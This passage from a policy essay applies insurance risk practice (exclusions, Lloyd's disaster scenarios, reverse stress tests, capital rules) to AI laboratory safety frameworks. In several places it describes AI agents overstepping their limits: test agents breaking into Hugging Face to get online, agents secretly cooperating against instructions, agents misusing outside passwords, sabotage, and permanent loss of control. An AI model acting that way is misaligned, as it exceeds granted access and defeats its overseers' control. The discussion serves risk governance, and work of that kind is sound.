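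None of the 26 products covers the combined losses that would follow if one AI provider failed and its customers claimed on many insurers at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new insurability problem among the 55 threats. A few individual policies neither include nor exclude the cause, so they might still pay some of those claims.

John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects to broad exclusions because they could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He said this on an earnings call covered in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often just changes an existing risk, and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss. Studer's argument is a good one, though Marsh earns money by arranging cover. Suppose a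 forklift with AI navigation hits a warehouse worker. Forklift accidents happened long before AI, and the firm's liability insurance would normally pay. Under a clause as broad as Berkley's, the insurer could refuse the claim because of the software, even if a faulty brake caused the accident.

### Where the excluded loss goes

Suppose an accounting firm pays an AI provider $120,000 a year, and the system's bad tax advice costs the firm's clients $5 million. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, and CSIS finds that other providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Under such terms, the provider would owe at most $120,000. If the firm's professional liability policy excludes AI, the firm must pay the other $4.88 million, and if it goes bankrupt, its clients lose the money. The firm could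 buy specialist AI insurance, but that market is small, with limits of $25–50 million per customer.

An exclusion could still reduce the total risk if it persuaded people to stop the activity. CSIS argues that being unable to insure an activity effectively prohibits it for many businesses, and points to the 2012 sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, after which exports fell sharply. The sanctions worked because nearly all major oil ports refuse uninsured tankers, and nobody in a similar position refuses uninsured AI. A cautious hospital might drop an AI tool that its insurer won't cover, but the largest developers can carry on without much insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, against claims in the billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. The exclusions are therefore likely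 to discourage small users of AI more than the companies that build it. CSIS would like a federal backstop for the largest AI losses, which would again change who pays.

### Declining an activity and leaving out a scenario

An AI laboratory can refuse a risk more completely than an insurer can. Excluding floods from a policy doesn't make them less likely, whereas a laboratory that never trains a model prevents any harm that model could have done. The benefit shrinks if a competitor trains a similar model anyway, much as some insurers saw an opportunity in terrorism cover when others stopped offering it.

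Training a model but not releasing it removes less of the risk than not training it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, so withholding them from customers would not have prevented the break-in. Restricted release works rather like a sublimit. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because of its hacking ability, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not eliminate the risk of misuse. CSIS notes that the restriction also kept underwriters from examining the model well enough to judge its risk.

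Leaving a scenario off a list of priorities does not reduce the risk. Suppose a laboratory runs thousands of AI agents and worries that some might secretly cooperate against its instructions. Because it has no agreed way to measure this, it leaves the scenario out of its safety plan and spends the money on risks it can test. The agents keep running, and secret cooperation is as likely as before. To call this an exclusion, the laboratory would have to show that it had stopped the activity creating the danger or that someone else had knowingly taken responsibility for it, and it has done neither. Its position is closer to that of Merck's property insurers, who had not planned for malware before NotPetya but still received a claim.

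Insurers said they left the terrorism market because they could not estimate the losses, and by leaving, they stopped taking on the exposure. The laboratory omits the risk for the same reason, but it remains exposed while cutting its spending.

A laboratory might reply that no research project would make secret cooperation between its agents less likely. A research budget of zero is then reasonable, but the laboratory can also change what it does, by running fewer agents together or giving them less access to the outside world. OpenAI could not have calculated the chance that its agents would attack another company, but without that number it could still have removed the impossible tasks that led them to look for a way to get online. This is easier to see in hindsight.

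A harder objection is that every activity has countless unmeasured dangers, so a laboratory that stopped for each one would never do anything. Broad AI exclusions have a similar defect, because a policy that excludes every claim involving software is hardly worth buying. The Lloyd's rule on state-backed attacks is a better precedent because it excludes only the extreme cases. A laboratory could likewise refuse to proceed only in scenarios where the harm might be permanent and the laboratory has no way to contain it. People would disagree about which scenarios qualify, and a laboratory racing others has an incentive to decide that few do.

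Unlike an AI laboratory, a foundation that specialises in biological weapons risk trains no models, so it can leave loss of control to others without making it more likely. It only needs to check that others are working on it. Often no one else is working on dangers inside a laboratory's own systems, because outsiders can study those systems only when the laboratory gives them access, as four companies did for METR in early 2026.

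AI laboratories could easily adapt Lloyd's requirement that policies state whether they cover cyber losses. For each scenario anyone has named, a laboratory would write down what it is spending, which activity it has given up or restricted, or who outside the laboratory has agreed to work on it. A blank entry would be equivalent to silent cover. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the entry for gradual loss of human influence would have been blank. The exercise requires no probabilities and would take a few days. It can't reveal a scenario nobody has thought of, and a laboratory could comply by writing "nothing" in every row, just as syndicates could comply by excluding all cyber losses.

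Even then, disclosure would help outsiders less than it helps an insurer's customers. A business that finds an AI exclusion in its policy can look for specialist cover or stop using the AI product. People who learn that a laboratory is doing nothing about a scenario cannot opt out of the consequences, though they can object or ask a government to intervene, as property owners and insurers did in 2002.

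## Testing against described scenarios

An insurer that has no idea how likely a peril is can still describe one event and add up what it would cost, because the cost depends mostly on policies it has on file. Estimating the probability takes either a long record or a good understanding of the cause.

Suppose an explosion destroys an offshore oil platform. A Lloyd's syndicate holds 5% of a $1.2 billion policy on the platform, 10% of a $200 million policy for cleaning up the oil, and a $10 million share of the crew's injury claims, so its claims total $90 million. If a reinsurer covers $50 million above the first $20 million, the syndicate pays $40 million itself. The calculation doesn't use the probability of an explosion, so the result is the same whether that probability is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. The test can therefore show a syndicate that it couldn't afford the $40 million, but not how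 much to pay for extra reinsurance, because a fair price depends on the probability.

### Lloyd's list and the two open entries

Lloyd's calls these described events realistic disaster scenarios, and each syndicate must estimate what they would cost on the policies it has sold or plans to sell. For the 2027 forecasts, Lloyd's prescribes twelve scenarios: two marine disasters, the loss of a major complex, two terrorist attacks, an aviation collision, two liability scenarios and four cyber scenarios. Syndicates mostly report natural disasters to Lloyd's as simulated losses instead, so these forecasts use scenarios mainly where simulation is weakest.

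The list changes slowly. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2004) had entries for satellites and political risks but none for cyber attacks. It also had two entries, Alternative A and Alternative B, that are still on the list. For these, each syndicate picks its own events, which must be "the most material accumulation risks" that the other scenarios don't cover. An accumulation is a set of policies that one event could hit together. A syndicate that insures many concerts and sports fixtures might name a long ban on public gatherings, but it cannot name a natural disaster in a region that an existing scenario covers.

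Lloyd's wants a realistic forecast of the largest loss each syndicate expects to face. In earlier years, some syndicates may instead have reported the most they were willing to lose, which could be far more than they would ever insure.

For 2027, syndicates must also send a short narrative return for Alternatives A and B, in which they name each scenario, say whether the disaster is non-natural and add any other comments they wish. Lloyd's will use the answers to work out how much non-natural catastrophe risk a syndicate carries, and so how mature its controls ought to be. The names could also help Lloyd's spot an event that threatens many syndicates but isn't on its own list. If two syndicates each report a loss of $80 million, for example, the figures alone don't show whether both scenarios involve the same port.

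### Checking the model against an expert

A scenario can also test a capital model, and Lloyd's validation guidance gives the steps. The validator chooses an event and works out its cost. An expert estimates how likely the event is, without relying on the model. The validator then compares that estimate with the model's probability under a pass or fail rule.

In the guidance's example, the expert judges an event to be 1-in-40 (a 2.5% chance each year), while the model puts it at 1-in-100 (1%). Suppose the rule allows the model's return period to be anywhere from half to twice the expert's, or 20 to 80 years. The model fails because its return period of 100 years is outside that range. If the event would cost $150 million, it adds $3.75 million to the average yearly loss using the expert's figure and $1.5 million using the model's.

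A failed test doesn't show whether the model or the expert is wrong, and past claims may not settle it. Suppose the expert rates an event as 1-in-40 and the model rates it as 1-in-100. The chance of 20 years without the event is 60% on the expert's estimate and 82% on the model's, so 20 quiet years favour the model by less than 1.4 to 1. The validator has to ask both sides for their reasons, then either change the model or write down why not. If the validator instead asks the expert to think again until the numbers agree, the test no longer checks the model.

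The test should be able to fail a model for overestimating risk as well as for underestimating it. Suppose the only rule were that a scenario must cost less than the model's 1-in-200 loss. The coastal insurer, with a 1-in-200 loss of $600 million, would pass on every scenario cheaper than that, however badly its model treated them. A test with both an upper and a lower bound would also fail a model that treated the 1-in-40 event as a 1-in-10 event. Overestimates matter because customers pay for them, and because they can hide omissions, as when an overestimate of hurricane losses happens to cover a missing flood.

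Two-sided tests need to distinguish the chance of one particular event from the chance of any loss that large. Suppose the expert puts a particular $150 million explosion at 1-in-200 and the model puts any loss of $150 million or more at 1-in-100. Both may be right, because other events can cost that much. In the guidance's example, the expert rates the event as more likely than the model's 1-in-100. If the model's figure covers all losses of that size, the two estimates conflict, because such losses can't be rarer than one of the events that cause them.

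An insurer lacks a precise probability for an unmodelled peril, but a rough estimate is enough for this test if the model omits the peril altogether. A model without floods gives the described flood a probability of zero, and a hydrologist who can't choose between 0.1% and 1% still knows that zero is too low.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, an insurer starts by assuming it has collapsed and works out what could have caused it. The Bank of England expects insurers to run such tests when they assess their own risks and capital. According to Lloyd's *Internal Model Validation*, the tests are meant to check that the insurer's model captures the kinds of event that managers think could make the business unviable, and that its probabilities agree with independent experts' views.

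The coastal insurer might first define failure, say as a yearly loss above its $600 million of capital. Managers looking for ways to lose that much will think of the severe hurricane, which is already in the model. A better way to find others is to map the insured properties and look for any area where more than $600 million of property sits close together. The map shows $2 billion on the river's flood plain. Someone then asks what could damage all of it at once, and a flood is an obvious answer.

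Next the insurer estimates that the flood would cost it $800 million and gets an independent estimate of its annual probability, perhaps 0.4%. It looks for the same event in the model and doesn't find it. Finally, the insurer adds flood losses to the model, buys reinsurance or insures fewer buildings near the river.

Scenario testing is more than brainstorming because an insurer can use a map of the property it covers to find dangerous concentrations before it knows what might destroy them. The map won't show every way the insurer could fail, though. A reinsurer may not pay after a hurricane, or customers may leave after a credit downgrade while the insurer still has money.

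Syndicates have found these tests hard to do well. According to Lloyd's *Model Validation workshop* (2019), reverse stress tests topped the lists of both critical and material issues when Lloyd's reviewed syndicates' validation reports for the 2019 underwriting year. A critical issue meant the report fell below minimum standards, and the syndicate faced a higher capital requirement if it didn't fix the problem. Practice may have improved since then.

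### How a past disaster could have been worse

Gordon Woo, a catastrophe specialist at the modelling firm RMS, recommends another source of scenarios, which he calls downward counterfactuals. These are ways a past disaster or near miss could have gone worse, which people consider less often than how it could have gone better.

Hurricane Andrew, which came ashore south of Miami, is a good example. The analyst first lists what could easily have been different, such as where the storm landed and how fast it moved. A small shift north would have put the strongest winds over the city, and day-ahead forecasts of a hurricane's track were often wrong by more than that. The analyst keeps the wind speeds the same and recalculates the damage for the properties in the new path. The $40 billion storms in AIR's catalogue, compared with Andrew's $15.5 billion, show roughly how much worse a Florida hurricane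 could be.

The second change produces a loss that the model doesn't cover. Andrew crossed Florida in about four hours. If it had stalled over Miami, days of rain would have flooded buildings that the wind hadn't damaged, and a model that calculates only wind damage would have included none of that loss. An insurer that studied only its claims from Andrew would have had no reason to consider such flooding.

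Changing enough details can turn any minor incident into a catastrophe, so the analyst should keep each change small and count how many the scenario needs. The method also needs a past event to start from. It suits AI fairly well because there have been many incidents and no catastrophe. For example, a laboratory could ask what the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have reached if the answers they wanted had been on a hospital's computers.

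### Three weeks of invented disasters

The largest recent scenario exercise in insurance was the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST), which the Bank of England's PRA ran in May 2026. It involved 25 large insurers, counting the Lloyd's market as one. Together they write more than 80% of premiums in the general insurance market that the PRA regulates, according to the Bank of England's *Update on 2026 DyGIST*.

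Insurers knew the shocks in advance in earlier tests, but in this exercise the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) revealed the scenario in instalments over three weeks. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q2 2026* (2026) lists the shocks as a global market downturn, a cyber attack on manufacturers, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, an Atlantic hurricane, a British windstorm and trouble collecting money from reinsurers. The PRA told firms not to hold formal board meetings, so some set up stand-in boards. The association compares the exercise to a fire drill, and the PRA was at least as interested in how firms made decisions as in their numbers.

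The windstorm, Nevis, shows how easily an insurer can estimate the loss from an event when a model covers it. The PRA told firms that industry estimates were converging on £12–16 billion, that such a loss was at least a 1-in-100-year event, and that the storm resembled Daria, a 1990 storm, but had stronger winds. Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026), a series of notes from AIR's parent company, matched Nevis to a storm in Verisk's catalogue with a British loss of £14.5 billion and a return period of about 140 years. The match also held for individual cities, with about £2.4 billion of damage in London and £0.6 billion in Birmingham. An insurer with Verisk's software could run that storm against its own policies to estimate its loss.

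The cyber attack was harder to assess. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the PRA found insurers differed considerably in how they assessed it and relied heavily on underwriters' judgement. Several insurers couldn't get enough detail about their customers' technology and suppliers, which limits how well they can size a described event. An underwriter can look up a customer's policy limit, but the insurer's files don't show whether the customer's factory would stop if a software supplier failed. The estimate is still worth having, but it should come with a wide range.

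The PRA published the results on 23 November. No insurer fell below its solvency capital requirement, the capital it must hold to survive a 1-in-200 year. Together, the insurers started with £183 of capital for every £100 required. The market downturn did the most damage, reducing this to £158. Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of the insured losses, and no reinsurer carried more than 10% of the losses from any one event.

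The recovery plans were less reassuring, because most firms would have exceeded their internal risk limits before acting, and some were counting on help from parent companies. The exercise did not test whether those parents could still afford to help after the same disasters.

Insurers complained that the test was unrealistic and created too much work. Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, called so many disasters in such a short time "very unlikely" and doubted that regulators could infer much for policy. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) reports that some firms cancelled staff leave. Hussain is right about the odds. If the four insured disasters each had a 1% yearly chance and were unrelated, all four would fall in the same year once in 100 million years. But the scenario didn't need to be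 likely, because the PRA wanted to see how firms cope when events happen faster than they can analyse them.

The results are much weaker evidence that insurers could survive an unmodelled peril. Most of the insured losses came from earthquakes and storms, which the models cover, and the largest fall in capital came from financial markets. The PRA has no plans to repeat the exercise before 2029, though it expects insurers to consider running their own live tests.

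### Four AI losses from an insurer

The next subject may be AI. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Rees, 2026) reports that the Bank was considering such a test in October 2026.

Insurers have begun to describe AI losses too. In September the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published a report with four scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the report says each scenario engages different policies but doesn't name them. Silent cover could be one reason for this caution.

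An insurer would have to add detail to these brief scenarios before it could estimate the losses. For the outage, it might assume that a provider used by 300 of its customers fails for three days, that policies pay for lost income after the first 12 hours, and that each customer loses $40,000 a day. The claims would then come to $30 million, or $15 million if only half of those customers depend on the provider. The insurer probably doesn't know which figure is closer, and firms had the same problem with the cyber attack in DyGIST.

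Even after a loss, an insurer may have little to check its estimate against. Joani Green of S-RM warns that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct what an AI system did. A business that keeps no record of prompts, responses and the software tools an agent used would struggle to show what caused its loss.

All four scenarios fit within CyberCube's six event families, and none involves a biological weapon or a lasting loss of control. A list of AI scenarios based on those of insurers would therefore leave out most of what safety funders worry about.

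### Two scenarios of each laboratory's own

AI laboratories could borrow Lloyd's two open entries. Each laboratory would estimate the size of each scenario on a shared list, perhaps starting from the dangerous capabilities in the European Union's code of practice. It would then name the two largest scenarios it could find outside the list and estimate their size too. An outside body would collect every laboratory's answers, as Lloyd's does for its market.

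A laboratory can use its records of what its systems can reach in the way an insurer uses its policies. Suppose 2,000 of its agents hold passwords for the accounts of 30 outside companies, and staff need six hours to notice a problem and cut the agents off. One scenario is that the agents misuse all of these accounts for six hours. The laboratory can ask the companies what that would cost them without estimating how likely the agents are to do it. This works like the map of insured property, because concentrated access is dangerous whatever the cause. It also suggests some easy fixes, such as giving the agents fewer passwords or shutting them down faster.

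The gravest scenarios can't be ranked by size. An insurer's loss usually stops at its policy limits, but a permanent loss of control could mean losing everything, and two scenarios in which everything is lost are the same size. The laboratory could still estimate the early stages, such as how much computing power a rogue agent could obtain in its first week. It could name a gradual loss of human influence as a risk, but any figure for its size would be arbitrary because there is no event to describe.

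Even a good estimate of a scenario's size doesn't show how much money to spend on it. The rule would mainly bring neglected scenarios to the attention of people who can act on them. If several laboratories named the same scenario, the outside body could add it to the shared list. If only one did, the body could ask the others to estimate its size the following year, which would take little effort and might reveal an exposure that nobody at those laboratories had considered.

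One objection is that vivid stories distort judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates, although every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable, so a laboratory that spent a week writing about rogue agents might well overestimate how likely they are.

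Asking only how much damage a scenario would do avoids part of this problem. When a laboratory also needs a probability, it should ask someone who hasn't read the scenario how likely any event causing that much damage would be. It should also vary the plot, to check that its response plan doesn't depend on the agents attacking through one particular cloud company. Some bias will remain, since people remember stories better than lists. But laboratories without written scenarios have this bias too, because they probably pay most attention to whatever was in the news.

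The other objection is that firms will choose convenient scenarios, and the insurance record gives some grounds for concern. Reverse stress tests also let a firm choose its own scenario, and Lloyd's put them at the top of its list of problems in 2019. A laboratory could choose a dramatic problem that it has already solved, or one so large that nobody could expect it to prepare.

A laboratory is more likely to answer honestly if naming a large scenario does not count against it. Lloyd's limits most scenario losses relative to capital but exempts Alternatives A and B for syndicates with their own internal models, so those syndicates can report a large loss for either without breaching a limit. The new narrative return weakens the effect a little, because a larger answer may now bring higher expectations. If an answer could delay a laboratory's next product, the laboratory would have a strong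 reason to name a small scenario. It would be better not to penalize laboratories for the size of their scenarios, and to hold them to account when a serious incident matches nothing they named.

Outsiders can also choose some of the scenarios. The PRA wrote the DyGIST scenarios itself and kept them secret until the exercise began. An evaluator with access to a laboratory's systems could propose a third scenario, and staff could suggest others anonymously. The outside body could then pick one and run it without warning, to see how long the laboratory really takes to cut its agents off. Staff would probably resent the disruption as much as the insurers did, so these tests couldn't happen often.

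Even honest scenario work may not affect decisions. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of Lloyd's managing agents found that many analyse climate scenarios but don't consistently consider the results useful for decisions, especially short-term business plans. Each laboratory should therefore state, next to each scenario, what it will change because of the result, even if it will only change how many of its AI agents have a password.

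## Capital rules for incomplete models

An insurer with enough capital can pay every claim from a peril even if it mispriced the peril, forgot to exclude it and never described it in a scenario. Capital is roughly the amount by which an insurer's assets exceed its expected payouts. Regulators set a minimum. Large insurers mostly calculate that minimum with models, so regulators also need rules for what the models leave out.

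### The 1-in-200 standard

In Britain and the European Union, the minimum is the solvency capital requirement (SCR). The PRA defines it as the loss of own funds that an insurer has a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding over one year, a confidence level of 99.5%. Own funds are roughly assets minus liabilities, so the calculation has to include falling share prices, reinsurers that fail to pay and old claims that cost more than expected, as well as new disasters. An insurer that exactly met the standard every year for 40 years would still have an 18% chance of losing all its capital in at least one of those years.

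An insurer can calculate its SCR with a standard formula or apply for permission to use an internal model, which is its own simulation of all these risks together. The licensed catastrophe model is only one part of that simulation. European law, which Britain carried over, requires an internal model to cover "all material risks", so the insurer is responsible for a peril its vendor left out, as in the PRA's tsunami example.

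Liability insurance can have a similar gap. One dangerous product can bring claims on hundreds of policies at once. If the insurer's data contains no such event, a model fitted to that data will treat the policies as nearly independent.

The duty extends to the vendor's default settings, so an insurer whose software treats storms as independent by default has to show that this suits its own business. Suppose storms costing £300 million each strike once in ten years on average. If they arrive independently, two or more will strike in about 0.47% of years, just under 0.5%, so the 1-in-200 loss is one storm, or £300 million. If storms tend to come in groups, the chance of two in a year rises above 0.5% and the 1-in-200 loss doubles to £600 million, though the average yearly loss is the same.

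The insurer also cannot rely on the vendor's general tests of the software. The PRA expects insurers to examine both an event loss table and the model that produced it.

### Admitting a gap

No insurer can model every material risk perfectly. A weakness that remains when an insurer seeks permission to use a model is called a residual model limitation. *Solvency II internal models* (Prudential Regulation Authority [PRA], 2024) sets out how the British regulator can still grant permission if there are safeguards. A separate PRA statement (2024) names two safeguards, which are extra capital and requirements on how the insurer does business or uses the model. For instance, the PRA could stop an insurer from selling more policies on a flood plain until the insurer had a flood model.

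An insurer can also act first by making a model limitation adjustment. It estimates how much capital the model leaves out because of the weakness, openly adds that amount to the model's result, records its reasons, and plans how to fix the model so that the adjustment can be removed.

The coastal insurer's model gives a 1-in-200 loss of $600 million. Including the river flood raises that figure to $800 million, so the adjustment is $200 million. To find it, the insurer has to compare the whole table with and without the flood. The flood's yearly chance is 0.4%, which is less than 1 in 200, so an insurer that analysed it separately would find a 1-in-200 loss of zero and conclude that it needed no capital for it.

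The adjustment still depends on a guess about probability. If the flood's yearly chance were 0.3%, the earthquake would set the 1-in-200 loss again and the adjustment would be zero. If hydrologists thought 0.3% and 0.8% equally plausible, the average would be 0.55% and the adjustment would again be $200 million. A real loss curve has thousands of events, so the figure would change more gradually, but the insurer could still argue for a much higher or lower one.

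Lloyd's scrutinises a syndicate more closely when its adjustments exceed 10% of its required capital. The flood adjustment would be 25% of the corrected figure. At that size, the syndicate's capital depends heavily on a judgement made outside the model, so someone should check who made it and how.

The plan to remove the adjustment matters because without it the insurer might hold the extra $200 million indefinitely and never learn more about floods. But removal is also risky, because an insurer could replace an openly acknowledged $200 million adjustment with a poor flood model that produces $50 million, and its documents would look better than before.

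### Why caution elsewhere does not count

An insurer might prefer to leave out the flood and point to caution elsewhere in the model. Suppose it deliberately sets the cost of the large earthquake at $800 million instead of $600 million. Its 1-in-200 loss is then $800 million, which is the correct figure for a portfolio that includes the flood.

The two errors cancel only while the business stays the same. If the insurer stops selling earthquake cover, its model will show a 1-in-200 loss of $300 million, from the strong hurricane. The correct figure, which includes the flood, is still $800 million. Dropping the earthquake policies removed the caution that had offset the missing flood, so the insurer is $500 million short even though its flood risk has not changed.

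Offsetting also distorts decisions within the firm. The model makes earthquake policies look too expensive and riverside policies look too cheap, so underwriters who follow it will sell more riverside cover. An explicit adjustment at least assigns the extra capital to flood risk.

### Limits on the tail at Lloyd's

Lloyd's adds its own limits because its central assets may have to pay when a member cannot. It introduced the tail limit in 2022 to stop syndicates from exposing the central fund to disproportionate risk, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's restricts syndicate tail risk to limit central fund exposure* (2022). Lloyd's tested the new limits on past data and found that only a few syndicates would have exceeded them.

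The current version of the rule, in Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), caps a syndicate's 1-in-500 insurance loss, after reinsurance, at 135% of its 1-in-200 loss. If the 1-in-200 loss is £200 million, the 1-in-500 loss can be at most £270 million. A syndicate with a 1-in-500 loss of £300 million could comply by buying reinsurance that pays only in very bad years. It could also take on more business that loses money in 1-in-200 years, since the limit reaches £300 million once its 1-in-200 loss passes £222 million. The rule limits how steeply losses rise beyond the 1-in-200 year, while the capital requirement covers their overall size.

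The coastal insurer would pass easily, because its 1-in-500 and 1-in-200 losses are both $600 million. It would pass even if its model included the $5 billion flood, whose yearly chance of 0.05% is too small to affect either figure. If the chance were 0.2%, the 1-in-500 loss would be $5 billion and the insurer would fail by a wide margin. So the limit extends Lloyd's assessment from 1-in-200 losses to 1-in-500 losses, but only for disasters included in the model.

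A syndicate without an internal model for insurance claims is exempt from the 135% limit. Instead, its 1-in-500 loss from natural catastrophes, after reinsurance, must not exceed its capital plus expected profit. In 2022 such syndicates had to meet both tests.

These rules concern the economic capital assessment, the amount of capital that Lloyd's requires for the syndicate. Lloyd's has long calculated it by taking the 1-in-200 loss, measured until every claim has been settled, and adding 35%. For the coastal insurer, that would raise $600 million to $810 million, which happens to be enough to cover the missing $800 million flood. A slightly larger flood would exceed that capital, and a general margin is cruder than an adjustment, but it provides some protection against a peril that the model omits entirely.

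Lloyd's also limits losses from its prescribed scenarios. For a syndicate with an internal model, the loss from any one scenario may not exceed 80% of capital plus expected profit before reinsurance is counted, or 30% afterwards. The syndicate that would face $90 million of claims from an oil platform explosion would pay $40 million of them itself. If its capital and expected profit total $120 million, its limits are $96 million before reinsurance and $36 million after. It would exceed the second limit by $4 million, so it must buy more reinsurance, insure a smaller share of the platform or raise about $13 million of capital.

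The limits don't apply to Alternatives A and B, the scenarios these syndicates choose themselves. They do apply to both scenarios for syndicates that use the Lloyd's Standard Model, because Alternatives A and B capture those syndicates' particular risks better than the common list does. For the other syndicates, the scenarios most likely to contain an unmodelled peril therefore have no cap.

### Adding 25% and running the model again

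Lloyd's uses its 25% test for wrong parameters to see how higher losses would affect capital after allowing for reinsurance and for risks that offset one another.

Reinsurance can make the effect much larger than 25%. Suppose a syndicate faces $300 million in hurricane claims, and its reinsurer covers up to $200 million above the first $100 million. The syndicate pays $100 million. If the claims are 25% higher, at $375 million, the reinsurer still pays only $200 million, so the syndicate pays $175 million, or 75% more. The PRA similarly expects internal models to allow for reinsurance running out.

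Spreading risk across perils has the opposite effect. If hurricanes contribute little to a syndicate's worst years, a large increase in hurricane losses barely changes its required capital. This result is useful when the syndicate's model is complete, but when the model has gaps, some of the reassurance may come from not having modelled the other perils properly.

### Regimes that list their perils

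Under the internal model rules, the insurer has to decide which perils are material. Other regimes write a list.

| Regime | Natural perils in the catastrophe charge | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model, Britain or EU | Every peril material to the insurer | 1-in-200 |
| EU standard formula | Windstorm, earthquake, flood, hail, subsidence | 1-in-200 |
| US risk-based capital | Hurricane, earthquake | 1-in-100 |

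The EU formula, in the Solvency II Delegated Regulation of 2015, adds charges for man-made disasters such as fires, marine and aviation accidents, and large liability claims. It has no separate natural-peril charge for wildfire. The American formula comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body. By 2024 the association was also collecting modelled losses from wildfires and severe convective storms, but for information only, with no effect on insurers' capital charges.

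The American method takes the 1-in-100 loss for each peril separately, squares the two figures, adds them and takes the square root. The coastal insurer's 1-in-100 hurricane loss is $300 million and its 1-in-100 earthquake loss is $100 million, so before any reinsurance the charge is

√(300² + 100²) = $316 million

The river flood doesn't affect the charge because it is not on the list. Adding it wouldn't change the charge either, since a flood with a 0.4% yearly chance is too rare to appear in a 1-in-100 loss. The $316 million isn't directly comparable with an SCR of $600 million, because American regulators combine it with charges for other risks and use the total mainly to decide when to intervene. But the example shows that a regime can list a peril and still require no capital for it.

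With a list of perils, every insurer answers the same questions, a supervisor can compare their answers, and no insurer can leave out an inconvenient peril by arguing that it is immaterial. But updating the list can take time. Convective storms were causing American insurers more than $30 billion of losses a year while regulators were still gathering information about them. Britain tries to limit this problem by letting its supervisor respond when an insurer's risks differ significantly from the standard formula's assumptions.

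### Where capital has failed

Lloyd's has found that past breaches of capital came largely from claims on old policies that cost more than syndicates had set aside (reserve deterioration) and from catastrophes in which much of the loss fell outside vendors' models.

Some breaches should happen even if every model is perfect. If 80 syndicates each have a 0.5% yearly chance of breaching, there will be eight breaches in 20 years on average. Breaches also tend to involve losses that the model underestimated, because a loss that it overestimated is unlikely to use up the capital. So the finding doesn't prove that the models were poor on average, but it does suggest that the duty to cover all material risks is hardest to meet in the years when it matters most. It also suggests that raising capital for modelled hurricanes would have left much of the problem unsolved.

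Reserve deterioration has a rough counterpart in AI. A laboratory may judge a model safe to release and later discover that outsiders can make it far more dangerous with new tools or further training. If the laboratory has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot take them back. Insurers' experience suggests regularly reviewing past release decisions as well as upcoming ones.

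### Margins and deadlines in AI safety frameworks

AI laboratories' safety frameworks resemble capital rules in that they set a threshold, test against it and require safeguards beyond it, but they have no equivalent of the 0.5%. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, is defined by what a model can do for a novice, and includes no probability of disaster above which the safeguards count as inadequate. Any margin therefore has to be measured in something other than probability.

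Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It set the warning signs to appear at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed the warning signs would have at most four times the effective compute by the next test, so it should still be short of the danger. This margin guards against a known ability arriving early but offers little protection against an ability the laboratory has no test for. An insurer's spare $210 million, by contrast, can pay for flood losses as readily as hurricane losses.

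Laboratories do admit gaps. OpenAI, for example, listed risks that need more research but set no deadlines for finding ways to measure them. The British procedure would require a laboratory to say what it will do until it can measure a risk. For example, a laboratory that cannot yet test how large groups of agents behave together could admit this, allow no more than 20 agents to work together without human approval, and set a date for having a test. If it missed the date, the limit would fall to ten.

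The rule against offsetting would also apply. A laboratory with unusually strict filters for biological questions could not use them to excuse a missing test for sabotage by its own agents, because the filters would not stop that sabotage.

The PRA praises insurers that specify when several minor model changes add up to a major one. If a firm reports only individual changes above 10%, ten successive increases of 4% would raise a figure by 48% without triggering a report. Likewise, an AI laboratory that retests only after a major upgrade could give an agent a longer memory, then a web browser, then a company's passwords, without its rules ever requiring a new assessment.

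### Independent review

The PRA requires regular validation by people independent of the model's development and operation, though they may work for the insurer. Directors don't have to be modelling experts, but they should be able to explain the model's main weaknesses. The firm should be able to show that its directors challenged the validation, considered how large the weaknesses were and acted on them.

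METR's recent work at Anthropic is among the closest AI equivalents. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review that November, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

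The criticism mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Although the timing doesn't show that METR caused the decision, it does show that an error in a risk report can bear directly on a safeguard, much as omitting flood from a model changes an insurer's required capital.

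Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Insurance supervisors also keep firms' models confidential. The main difference is that a supervisor who finds a serious weakness can demand more capital or refuse permission to use the model. METR could publish its disagreement, but readers had to judge it without seeing the redacted evidence.

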